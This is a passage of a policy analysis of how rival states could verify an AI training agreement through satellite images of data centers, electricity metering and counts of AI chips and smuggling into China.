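Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, raised this kind of objection in late 2024. They argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because analysts cannot easily tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists study agrees that no camera can see the chips from above, but it defends images as an independent check on construction and a basis for broad estimates of capacity. Epoch partly answers the point about power, because it can estimate how much a site could draw, though not how much it actually draws. The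 fourfold range for Horinger suggests that Heim and Pilz were right about chips.

### Would two agencies reach the same figure?

Epoch has six estimates of the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Some of the six come from Epoch's own models, so the range does not show how much estimates from two organizations working separately would differ. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also uses satellite images to model data centers, but it sells the results to clients, which makes a public comparison difficult.

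To illustrate roughly how often two agencies would disagree, suppose each must decide whether a site's power capacity is above some limit. Suppose also that each agency's estimate, like Epoch's, is within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity four times out of five, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| True capacity of the site | Chance that one agency puts it below the limit | Chance that the two agencies disagree |
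|---|---|---|
| 5% above the limit | 43% | 49% |
| 20% above | 24% | 37% |
| 40% above | 10% | 18% |
| twice the limit | 0.4% | 0.8% |

In the running example, the one-period rule requires the two sides' readings to match in more than 94% of periods. Readings from two independent agencies would match that often only for sites above roughly 1.6 times the limit or below 0.6 times the limit.

The sides would agree more often if they shared a method. Two agencies that applied Epoch's published model to the same images would make the same mistake about the condensers in Wisconsin, and each could predict the other's conclusion. Using a simpler measure would also help, because analysts who disagree about a site's capacity in megawatts may still agree that it has four finished buildings.

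Disagreements about buildings also tend to last. Mailath and Morris assume that each period brings fresh errors, so a few matching readings bring both sides back into agreement. But a data center looks much the same from month to month, and two agencies that judge its capacity differently in March will probably still do so in June. A rule that uses only recent readings cannot resolve a disagreement that recurs with each new image.

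Other mismatches come from the dates of the images. On March 5, 2026, a crane still stood over one of the Horinger buildings, and Epoch judged that the building was not yet running at full capacity. An image from May 12 showed that it was operating. An agency whose last clear image was from March would have missed this change until it got a new one. Epoch lists only seven high-resolution images of Horinger and two of Zhangbei. Governments with their own satellites can look more often, though clouds still block ordinary cameras.

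### When images contradict the record

Company announcements are fully public, so all sides see the same ones, but they come from the party being monitored. The Federation of American Scientists study compared announcements with images of a data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on the 100 MW site, and a free satellite image from the previous day confirmed this.

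In April 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The site was due to operate by the third quarter of 2025, but the company later gave December 2026 as the completion date for an initial phase.

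The study's other case is xAI's original Colossus data center in Memphis, where photographs contradicted permits rather than announcements. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but 35 were visible by April 2025. The photographs came from a commissioned flight, which a foreign government could not easily arrange over a rival's territory. The study argues, however, that satellite images could also have revealed the turbines. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

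Analysts could also use images of Colossus to roughly check its electricity supply. One substation was about the same size as another that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, so they could infer a similar capacity, and the utility's plans supported this. The estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

Analysts already knew where both sites were and what they were for. According to the study, images alone probably can't reliably reveal an unknown data center, because even a very large one may look too much like other industrial buildings. This is a serious limitation for an agreement about secret training runs.

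### How much of the world's computing has anyone located?

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company statements or other databases, then studies it with images and permits. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered. *How to Catch a GPU* applies the same percentage to a larger total of 20.2 million chips. By September 2026, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*, coverage had reached 44% across 86 sites. The latest estimate, from December 3, is 46%, and the database now has 99 sites.

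Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and deliberately leaves out many older and smaller ones, so the other half is not necessarily hidden. But the estimate of 46% has a 90% range of 30% to 79%, so the total is too uncertain to rule out a large undeclared site.

Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch's data, counted three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributed the low number to the limits of open sources. Epoch itself now lists at least four: Horinger, Zhangbei, Ulanqab and another Huawei site at Wuhu. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data center regions and examined the leading candidates in depth. They found that only Ulanqab and Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

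Analysts can often find permits, utility statements and posts by executives about American sites. Chinese records can also help. Epoch, for example, used a local government notice to estimate when one Horinger building would open. But permits are harder to find in some countries than in others, so outside analysts may have to rely more on images to study Chinese sites. Beijing can therefore learn more from public documents about American construction than Washington can about Chinese construction. Washington can also use the documents about American sites to help predict what Beijing will conclude.

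### How small can a site be before satellites miss it?

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 to recognize data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the program identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The paper does not give the sample size, so the result above 10 MW may rest on few cases. The detection rate also doesn't show how often such a program would mistake other buildings for data centers.

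*How to Catch a GPU* combines this result with evidence on cooling equipment to estimate what satellites can find at different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | very large cooling plant | detectable | hard to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers | mostly detectable | may escape detection |
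| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | much harder to detect | harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | nothing distinctive to see | nothing distinctive to see |

Detection becomes much harder below 10 MW because smaller data centers look more like ordinary buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a group of towers beside such a small building stands out. A site a tenth that size can use air-cooled chillers, which are common on supermarkets and offices.

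The paper presents the 10,000 figure cautiously, since it rests on a single open study. That study shows that sites of this size can be detected, not that smaller ones can't be. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. The effect of deliberate concealment is especially uncertain.

The limit depends on electric power, so more efficient chips fit more computing beneath it. At the ratios in the earlier table, 10 MW supports about 1,900 H100-equivalents with Zhangbei's chips, 4,800 with Horinger's and 12,000 with Colossus 2's. China's less efficient chips currently make its data centers easier to find for a given amount of computing, but this advantage for foreign observers will shrink if those chips improve.

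Whether it matters that a site is too small for satellites to detect reliably depends on the agreement's training-compute threshold. If chips run at 40% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days. A site with 1,000 would need about five months, and satellites would probably miss it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about five months on 10,000 H100-equivalents, and satellites can usually detect a building that holds that many if nobody hides it. Satellite monitoring therefore works much better for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP or more than for one of 10²⁵.

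When a secret data center is barely detectable, the cheating state also cannot easily tell whether its rival has recognized it.

### Buildings are shared evidence, but their use is not

Construction of a large site does well on most of the four tests for a source of evidence. Different agencies can date when land was cleared and count finished buildings with little disagreement. The state that owns the site can look at similar images and, because Epoch publishes its method, repeat the calculation. Secret government satellites may reveal more, but they are unlikely to change the conclusion that a large data center is under construction.

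Construction also gives early warning. At Horinger, the first building opened in June 2025, 20 months after the land was cleared in October 2023. At Ulanqab, the same process took about 15 months. A rival that spotted either site at the start would have had more than a year to respond before anyone could train a model there.

A new data center does not violate the reference agreement, which restricts only secret training runs. According to TechNode (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. Unnamed sources told reporters that the company would use them for inference, which means running finished models for users, and currently had no plans to train models there. Satellite images could confirm that the site exists and roughly show its capacity. But the buildings might look the same if DeepSeek later began training there,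 and the Chinese government could not use the images to prove that no training was taking place.

It may also be unclear who is using a site. Epoch lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab, but marks both entries as speculative. It also lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site, with the same label. Rental agreements between AI developers and data center companies are often secret, so even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity may not show who controls it. This uncertainty matters most in third countries. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, other governments need to know about the rental before they can hold Beijing responsible for a training run there.

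Early warning applies only to new capacity. The 99 sites in Epoch's database already have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and their owners could switch some of it from serving customers to a secret training run without building anything. Images would make violations easier to detect if an agreement limited the data centers themselves, because an extra hall would be a violation whatever its chips were doing.

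## Does electricity use give a shared signal?

Satellite images give a rough idea of how much power a data center could use, but not of how much it is using. Actual electricity use follows the computing more closely, and *How to Catch a GPU* finds power monitoring in five of the eight proposed AI agreements it compares. For such monitoring, a rival can study a site's substation, cooling equipment and heat from outside, but normally only the site's owner, the utility and the government of the country where the site stands (the host) can read the meter.

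### What a rival can infer from outside

Heat is better evidence of activity than a substation or cooling units, because a running data center has to get rid of it constantly. In December 2025, the satellite company SatVu released a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. The site uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, describes this one as revealing "near-real-time activity", but it was probably about two years old when released. The company plans a fleet of ten satellites, which Payload reports could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

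Warm cooling equipment shows that chips are running, but chips give off heat whatever they compute. Even an exact figure for a site's total power use would leave some doubt about how much its computers use. Epoch AI puts the total at 20–50% above what the computers draw, so if a site uses 100 MW, its computers could be drawing 67 to 83 MW. Rival agencies can at least collect much the same thermal images, as they can with pictures of buildings.

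### Finding a small site from grid data

Meters can detect much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examines how well a government could find them within its own country. The worry is distributed training, in which many small sites each train a copy of a model and occasionally exchange updates. Each site can then stay far below the roughly 10 MW that satellites can reliably detect. Parshall's smallest case is a site with 16 H100 chips, the most computing a site could have without registration under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

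Each chip draws about 1 kW, including its share of the server. Cooling adds about 60%, bringing the site's total to 26 kW. An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so the site uses about as much electricity as 20 homes and would stand out on a residential meter.

An AI site is easier to hide behind a commercial meter, since about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. But most businesses close at night, while an AI site runs around the clock. Utilities measure this difference with the load factor, average use divided by peak use, which is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for an AI site. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. An AI site on its own meter would therefore stand out, and inspectors could visit the few ordinary buildings that look similar. About 85% of American commercial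 meters already collect the hourly or 15-minute data needed for this test.

The search is harder if the AI site shares a larger customer's meter. Parshall assumes that the customer must use at least five times as much electricity as the AI site, because a bigger share would be noticeable. On this assumption, about 235,000 American sites are large enough to host 16 chips. Inspectors can't tell from the meter data which of these sites have the chips, so they have to visit some at random.

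The number of visits inspectors need depends on how many AI sites the training run uses. If the run uses *S* sites and inspectors visit a share *x* of the possible hosts, the chance of missing every site is about (1 − *x*)^*S*. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, finished within two years, would take about 131 sites of 16 chips. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them by visiting 2.3% of the hosts, or roughly 2,650 a year.

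| Size of training run (FLOP) | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year if inspectors know the site size | Inspections a year if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Small runs are the hardest to catch because they use fewer sites, which makes a random visit less likely to reach one of them.

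These figures assume that inspectors always recognize an AI site when they visit its host. If they miss half of the sites, the figures for 16-chip sites double. A simple screen of electricity bills would also overlook some sites behind medium-sized customers, and covering those would roughly double the number of places to check. With both problems, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10,600 inspections a year, still well below OSHA's total, but a run of 10²⁵ would take about 96,000.

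Parshall's conclusion covers only a "domestic case" in which the government trusts the meters. The evaders are private groups that the government wants to find. If the government were running the secret program, it would control the inspectors and could pressure the utilities.

### Stolen electricity in British Columbia

Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the provincial utility, BC Hydro. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 of these grow sites at the peak, each drawing 20–40 kW, about as much as a 16-chip AI site.

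BC Hydro installed smart meters for nearly all its customers. It also began comparing the electricity entering each feeder, a line from a substation to customers, with the total on the meters along it. A gap larger than normal losses in the wires suggests theft, and field crews can look for the source. The system had 9,116 measurement points by December 2015. According to BC Hydro's *Smart Metering program*, theft fell by more than 80%, and BC Hydro expected to lose no more than 175 gigawatt-hours in the year the program ended.

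The feeder comparison can explain only part of the decline in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, and Parshall notes that BC Hydro did not start building feeder data into its search until October 2014. The utility attributes the decline to the whole program, which also included better analysis of customers' meters and more field inspections.

The comparison also detects only unmetered electricity. An AI site that paid its bills would leave no gap, even if it shared another customer's meter. BC Hydro had a strong reason to look for thieves because theft cost its customers about $100 million a year. A utility has no such reason to investigate a customer who pays, so a government would have to order the search.

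### Can power use show what the chips are doing?

The rhythm of a site's power use may show whether anyone is training a model there, which finding the site does not establish. During training, thousands of chips compute together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips that serve users have no such common rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

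*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect this rhythm with a single meter for the whole facility. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a search at one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. The program instead splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in every piece, and looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only slowly. Engineers developed the technique for sonar, and astronomers use it to search for gravitational waves.

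In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods that had no large training run. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Ordinary billing data are far too coarse for this, since BC Hydro's meters record one total per hour.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. The most effective escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a test that combined a full day of evidence still detected 87% of the runs. In a small experiment, this disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to the same standard.

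A false alarm rate of 1% would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site. The full-day test is much stricter and is designed to flag at most one honest site in a thousand. Applied to 100 honest data centers, it would give at least one false alarm about 9.5% of the time. That is close to the 10% in the running example, where monitoring also misses half of all lone violations. On these figures, a trusted meter at every large site would give much better evidence than the running example assumes.

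Detection may be harder at real data centers. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large facility, and they built their own model of the power used to serve users. Other repetitive work, such as processing large batches of requests, can produce a similar rhythm and cause false alarms. Parshall found that the rhythm of even a 16-chip site can show up further along the power lines, but searching the whole grid would produce more false alarms. At one a day on each of the country's 200,000 feeders, there would be six million a month.

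The reference agreement adds a further difficulty because it allows declared training. A training rhythm is suspicious at a site that is supposed to serve users only, but inspectors should expect one where a run has been declared. At such a site, they would need to know whether it was doing more computing than it had declared.

Total energy use turns out to be a poor guide to that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

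energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead.

The meter measures only total energy. The energy per operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, so the same total can come from very different amounts of computing. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work a perfect meter could fail to rule out, as a share of the most work the machine could do in the declared number format. The worst case was 116%, which is possible because chips run some formats faster than others. An operator who scheduled work to match the expected energy could hide at least 41%. If inspectors could rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the agreement imposed further restrictions, the share fell to 5.9%.

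If these shares also held for a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a 41% gap would leave room for an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. With a 5.9% gap, the same run would take more than three months.

Sensors closer to the chips can tell kinds of work apart more directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing to individual chips ten million times a second. Their method used five-second recordings to distinguish training, serving users and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on previously unseen models. But someone has to attach a probe inside the server, and governments are reluctant to give rivals that kind of access.

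### Who holds the data?

Meter data normally go to the host country's utility. In Canada, for example, BC Hydro's meters send the company encrypted readings three times a day. The utility said in a letter published in Arrow Lakes News that the law prevents it from giving customer information to third parties unless another law requires it. If Canada were party to an AI agreement, its government could perhaps obtain the readings, but a rival government would not see them.

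China's campaign against bitcoin mining shows how much a host can do with such data. In June 2021, authorities in Sichuan ordered the closure of 26 projects that the state-owned utility had flagged. That September, as Parshall recounts, the national government told officials to search records of abnormal electricity use for other mines. Researchers at Cambridge had no access to those records. They used data from mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power, and estimated that China still had 22.3% of the world's bitcoin mining that month. They could do this because bitcoin miners work with pools that outsiders can study, which a secret training run would not have to do.

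In the theory's terms, electricity data held by the host country give its rival no signal. Beijing can use such data to enforce the agreement against Chinese companies, but Washington learns nothing from them unless its spies steal them.

An agreement could require governments to exchange electricity data, but a shared number is useful only if the rival can trust it. Suppose each government publishes its own figures, and a government with a secret program leaves that program out. Both sides would always have the same reading, and it would always be good, so *p*, *q* and *r* in the running example would all be equal. The one-period rule deters cheating only if δ(3*p* − 2*q* − *r*) is greater than 1. Here it would be zero however patient the two states were, so the rule would not deter cheating.

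Outside evidence can expose some false figures. If China reported that a large data center was idle, a thermal image could show its cooling units running. A smaller lie would be harder to detect, because analysts can estimate a site's capacity only roughly, and a site may run well below capacity even when its reported figures are true.

Kimpson and colleagues' detection method avoids this problem by assuming that the inspecting side owns the meter and that the operator cannot tamper with it. Such a meter could give a nearly public reading. The operator in their tests already knows the detection program and its alarm threshold, and the meter's errors are tiny compared with the normal fluctuations in power use. Beijing could therefore put a second meter on the same cable, run the same program and predict nearly every American alarm, including the false ones, whereas two separate intelligence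 services can seldom predict each other's findings so well.

Both governments would first have to accept the device. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat power meters and similar sensors as one of six layers of verification. They call for extensive vetting and strict limits on what the devices can do, since a sensor could leak sensitive information. Suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures still need development, and they expect that states could get around this layer until research makes substantial progress.

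Even trusted meters of this kind would cover only the sites where they were installed under the agreement. Searching for undeclared sites would still depend on grid data that the host collects and could alter.

### Sites that generate their own power

Grid data also miss electricity that never crosses the grid. Parshall sets off-grid power aside, although it is common at the largest industrial sites. AI companies use it too. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI used gas turbine permits to help estimate that Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio draws about 691 MW. A meter on the data center's own supply would also record this power, but only at sites with such a meter.

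Outside evidence partly fills the gap for large sites, because turbines are big, hot and hard to mistake. In SatVu's *Hot or Not*, thermal images of a natural gas export plant showed different turbines running on two occasions. A rival could watch a data center's turbines this way, and the host could buy similar images to see what its rival sees. Small generators are much more common and would attract less attention, so an undeclared site that ran on them might give neither the utility nor the rival a useful reading.

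## Can rivals agree on how many AI chips each has?

A state that could count its rival's AI chips would have less need to find every data center and measure its electricity use. If China declared one million H100-equivalents but Washington had counted two million, the gap would be a warning even if Washington didn't know where the undeclared chips were. Such a count looks feasible because so few companies can make advanced AI chips.

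### Who sees each step of the supply chain

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make almost all of the world's most advanced logic chips, and it also dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips need. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and AMD, Google and Amazon design others. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build them into servers.

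All these companies are in the United States or in places that work closely with it, so the US government can ask for their records and require licenses for their exports. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center.

China is building a second supply chain, in which Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC makes the processors and CXMT makes the memory. Beijing can ask these companies how much they produce, while Washington has to estimate it. Beijing can also more easily learn about chips that enter China in violation of American rules, because selling them there is legal. But it may not have a complete list, since the chips pass through many small dealers.

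The two supply chains overlap. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. So a manufacturer can count everything that leaves its factory without knowing who will end up with it.

### Who owns the world's AI chips?

*How to Catch a GPU* uses a count in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. The paper calls these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, because Epoch uses that unit for its total of about 20 million.

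Chips without a named owner are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI thinks that most of the Nvidia computing power it cannot assign may belong to "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips. But some of that computing power is probably in China. Epoch's Chinese category leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch assumes that smuggled chips did not come from Nvidia's largest customers, so most of them would be among the 3.36 million. On Epoch's central estimate of smuggling, they would make up about a fifth of that group.

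The count describes the end of 2025 and is already far out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the entire earlier stock. Epoch's newer figures, in *Geopolitics of AI*, use customs records and estimates of domestic production to trace where chips have gone. They show that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

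Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. An agency whose records were one quarter behind would therefore underestimate the latest quarter's sales by about 20%. Such delays are common, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to a server maker, and the chips may take months to reach a working data center.

China's share also depends on which chips count as Chinese. The 1.12 million with unnamed Chinese owners were 5.5% of the world total, and adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise the share to about 9%. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad and puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14%.

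| How China gets the computing | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 7 |

The last column roughly shows how far two careful analysts could disagree. Legal purchases leave little to dispute because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The range for smuggling is so wide that one reasonable estimate could be seven times another.

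ChinaTalk also used a second method, working backward from the computing needed to train and serve Chinese models. It gave almost the same total, and the two analysts compared results only after finishing. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second. An H100 can perform about one petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so the official figure could mean either 1.6 million or 0.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on the precision. Two governments could accept the same figure and still disagree by a factor of two about how many H100-equivalents China has.

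### How many chips have smugglers brought into China?

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, made the first of the main public estimates of chip smuggling into China. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI built a larger model in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

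| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. For 2025, Epoch's median is 280,000 chips, 30% more than ChinaTalk's 216,000. The gap grows to 54% in H100-equivalents because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were Nvidia's newer and more powerful B200s and B300s. For 2024, ChinaTalk treated CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, but CNAS's mix includes many older A100s and comes to only about 103,000 H100-equivalents.

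Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling that nobody has detected. Epoch collected indictments and news investigations that together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. It then guessed what share of all smuggling these cases represent, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 375,000 at a share of 80% and three million at a share of 10%. As a check, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell. That gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases.

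In one of the two largest cases, prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. When the news broke, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. But the American government had been suspicious for much longer and had put a hold on shipments to the front company well before the indictment. During that time, Washington had information that outside analysts lacked, and Beijing could not be sure what Washington had concluded.

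The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia counted the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The gap does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

Trade records can reveal similar gaps between countries. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Chinese customs apparently recorded goods that Malaysian customs missed, so a chip that one government considers contraband can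 appear in another's records as an ordinary import.

The newest estimate is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Assuming that figure means IT power, Epoch's power figures for each chip convert it to about 1.0 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or 1.8 million if they were all B200s. Some of the increase over Epoch's median may reflect smuggling in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has maintained that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Quartz reported that a senior Commerce Department official contradicted him.

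The public estimates overlap partly because they share a method. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch's model of the dealers follows CNAS's, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. As with data centers, a shared model would still help governments coordinate, but two intelligence services with separate informants would have no common starting point.

Suppose an agreement limits how many undeclared chips a country may hold, and two agencies each estimate that number with as much uncertainty as Epoch's estimate and with independent errors. By a rough calculation, their verdicts on whether the country is over the limit would match 94% of the time, as the one-period rule requires, only if the true number were above about 2.6 times the limit or below about 0.4 times the limit. For the power capacity of a known data center, the same calculation gave 1.6 and 0.6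 times the limit.

### How many chips does Huawei make?

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now puts the year's output at 800,000. Some of the gap may come from chips Huawei built with stockpiled foreign processors from TSMC, which an estimate of what Chinese factories could produce would leave out.

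Epoch's median for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. TrendForce describes a report that allows for two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, on assumptions it calls highly optimistic.

Analysts broadly agree on what limits Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that the stock of TSMC processors would soon run out but that SMIC would have enough capacity to replace them. That leaves memory as the main constraint, and Epoch builds its estimate from Huawei's possible sources of it:

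- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that CXMT can make in quantity;
- 430,000 with HBM that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in 2025;
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM.

About a third of the total therefore depends on memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Huawei knows how much it has left, and the Chinese government can ask it, but outsiders have to estimate the amount from old shipments and occasional teardowns.

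Confusion over units adds to the problem. Forkast gives Huawei a theoretical ceiling of 1.6 million "dies", the individual pieces of silicon in a chip, based on 13 million stacks of HBM. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million finished chips. Each chip has two processor dies, so a reader who took "dies" literally would halve Huawei's possible output.

Huawei's revenue offers a loose check on the figure of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expects $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on orders it has already received. That would average $8,000 per chip, whereas Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the best model. If every chip sold for $20,000, Huawei would be selling only 600,000. Huawei also sells cheaper chips, but outsiders do not know the proportions well enough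 to determine the total.

Even an exact count would leave a dispute about performance. Epoch converts the 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents based on their rated speed, but expects them to do less in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese computing systems as a lower bound rather than a firm total, because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque.

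### How many does DeepSeek have?

Two estimates for the same laboratory can give the same number of chips but imply different amounts of computing power. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips that month, but as a mix of about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. An H800 is about as fast as an H100, but an H20 is only about 15% as fast, so SemiAnalysis's mix comes to roughly 24,500 H100-equivalents, about half of Wang's figure.

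DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. That number covers only one training run, so it doesn't contradict either estimate of how many chips the company owned. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s despite the export ban. Nvidia replied that its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. Washington and an American company with detailed sales records were publicly disagreeing about which chips a Chinese lab had.

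DeepSeek's next chip purchase may be easier for Beijing to track than for Washington. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, says the 160,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia are Huawei Ascend 950DTs. By Epoch's figures, these chips would equal about 80,000 H100-equivalents and make up half of the 950DTs Huawei can produce in 2026, so the order would be obvious in Huawei's books.

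### Computing that China rents abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. The largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

Counts of chip ownership miss these arrangements by design. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, even if a single customer uses them all. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent, and own very little of the computing they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* describes a separate count of who uses chips, but that count covers only five developers, all American.

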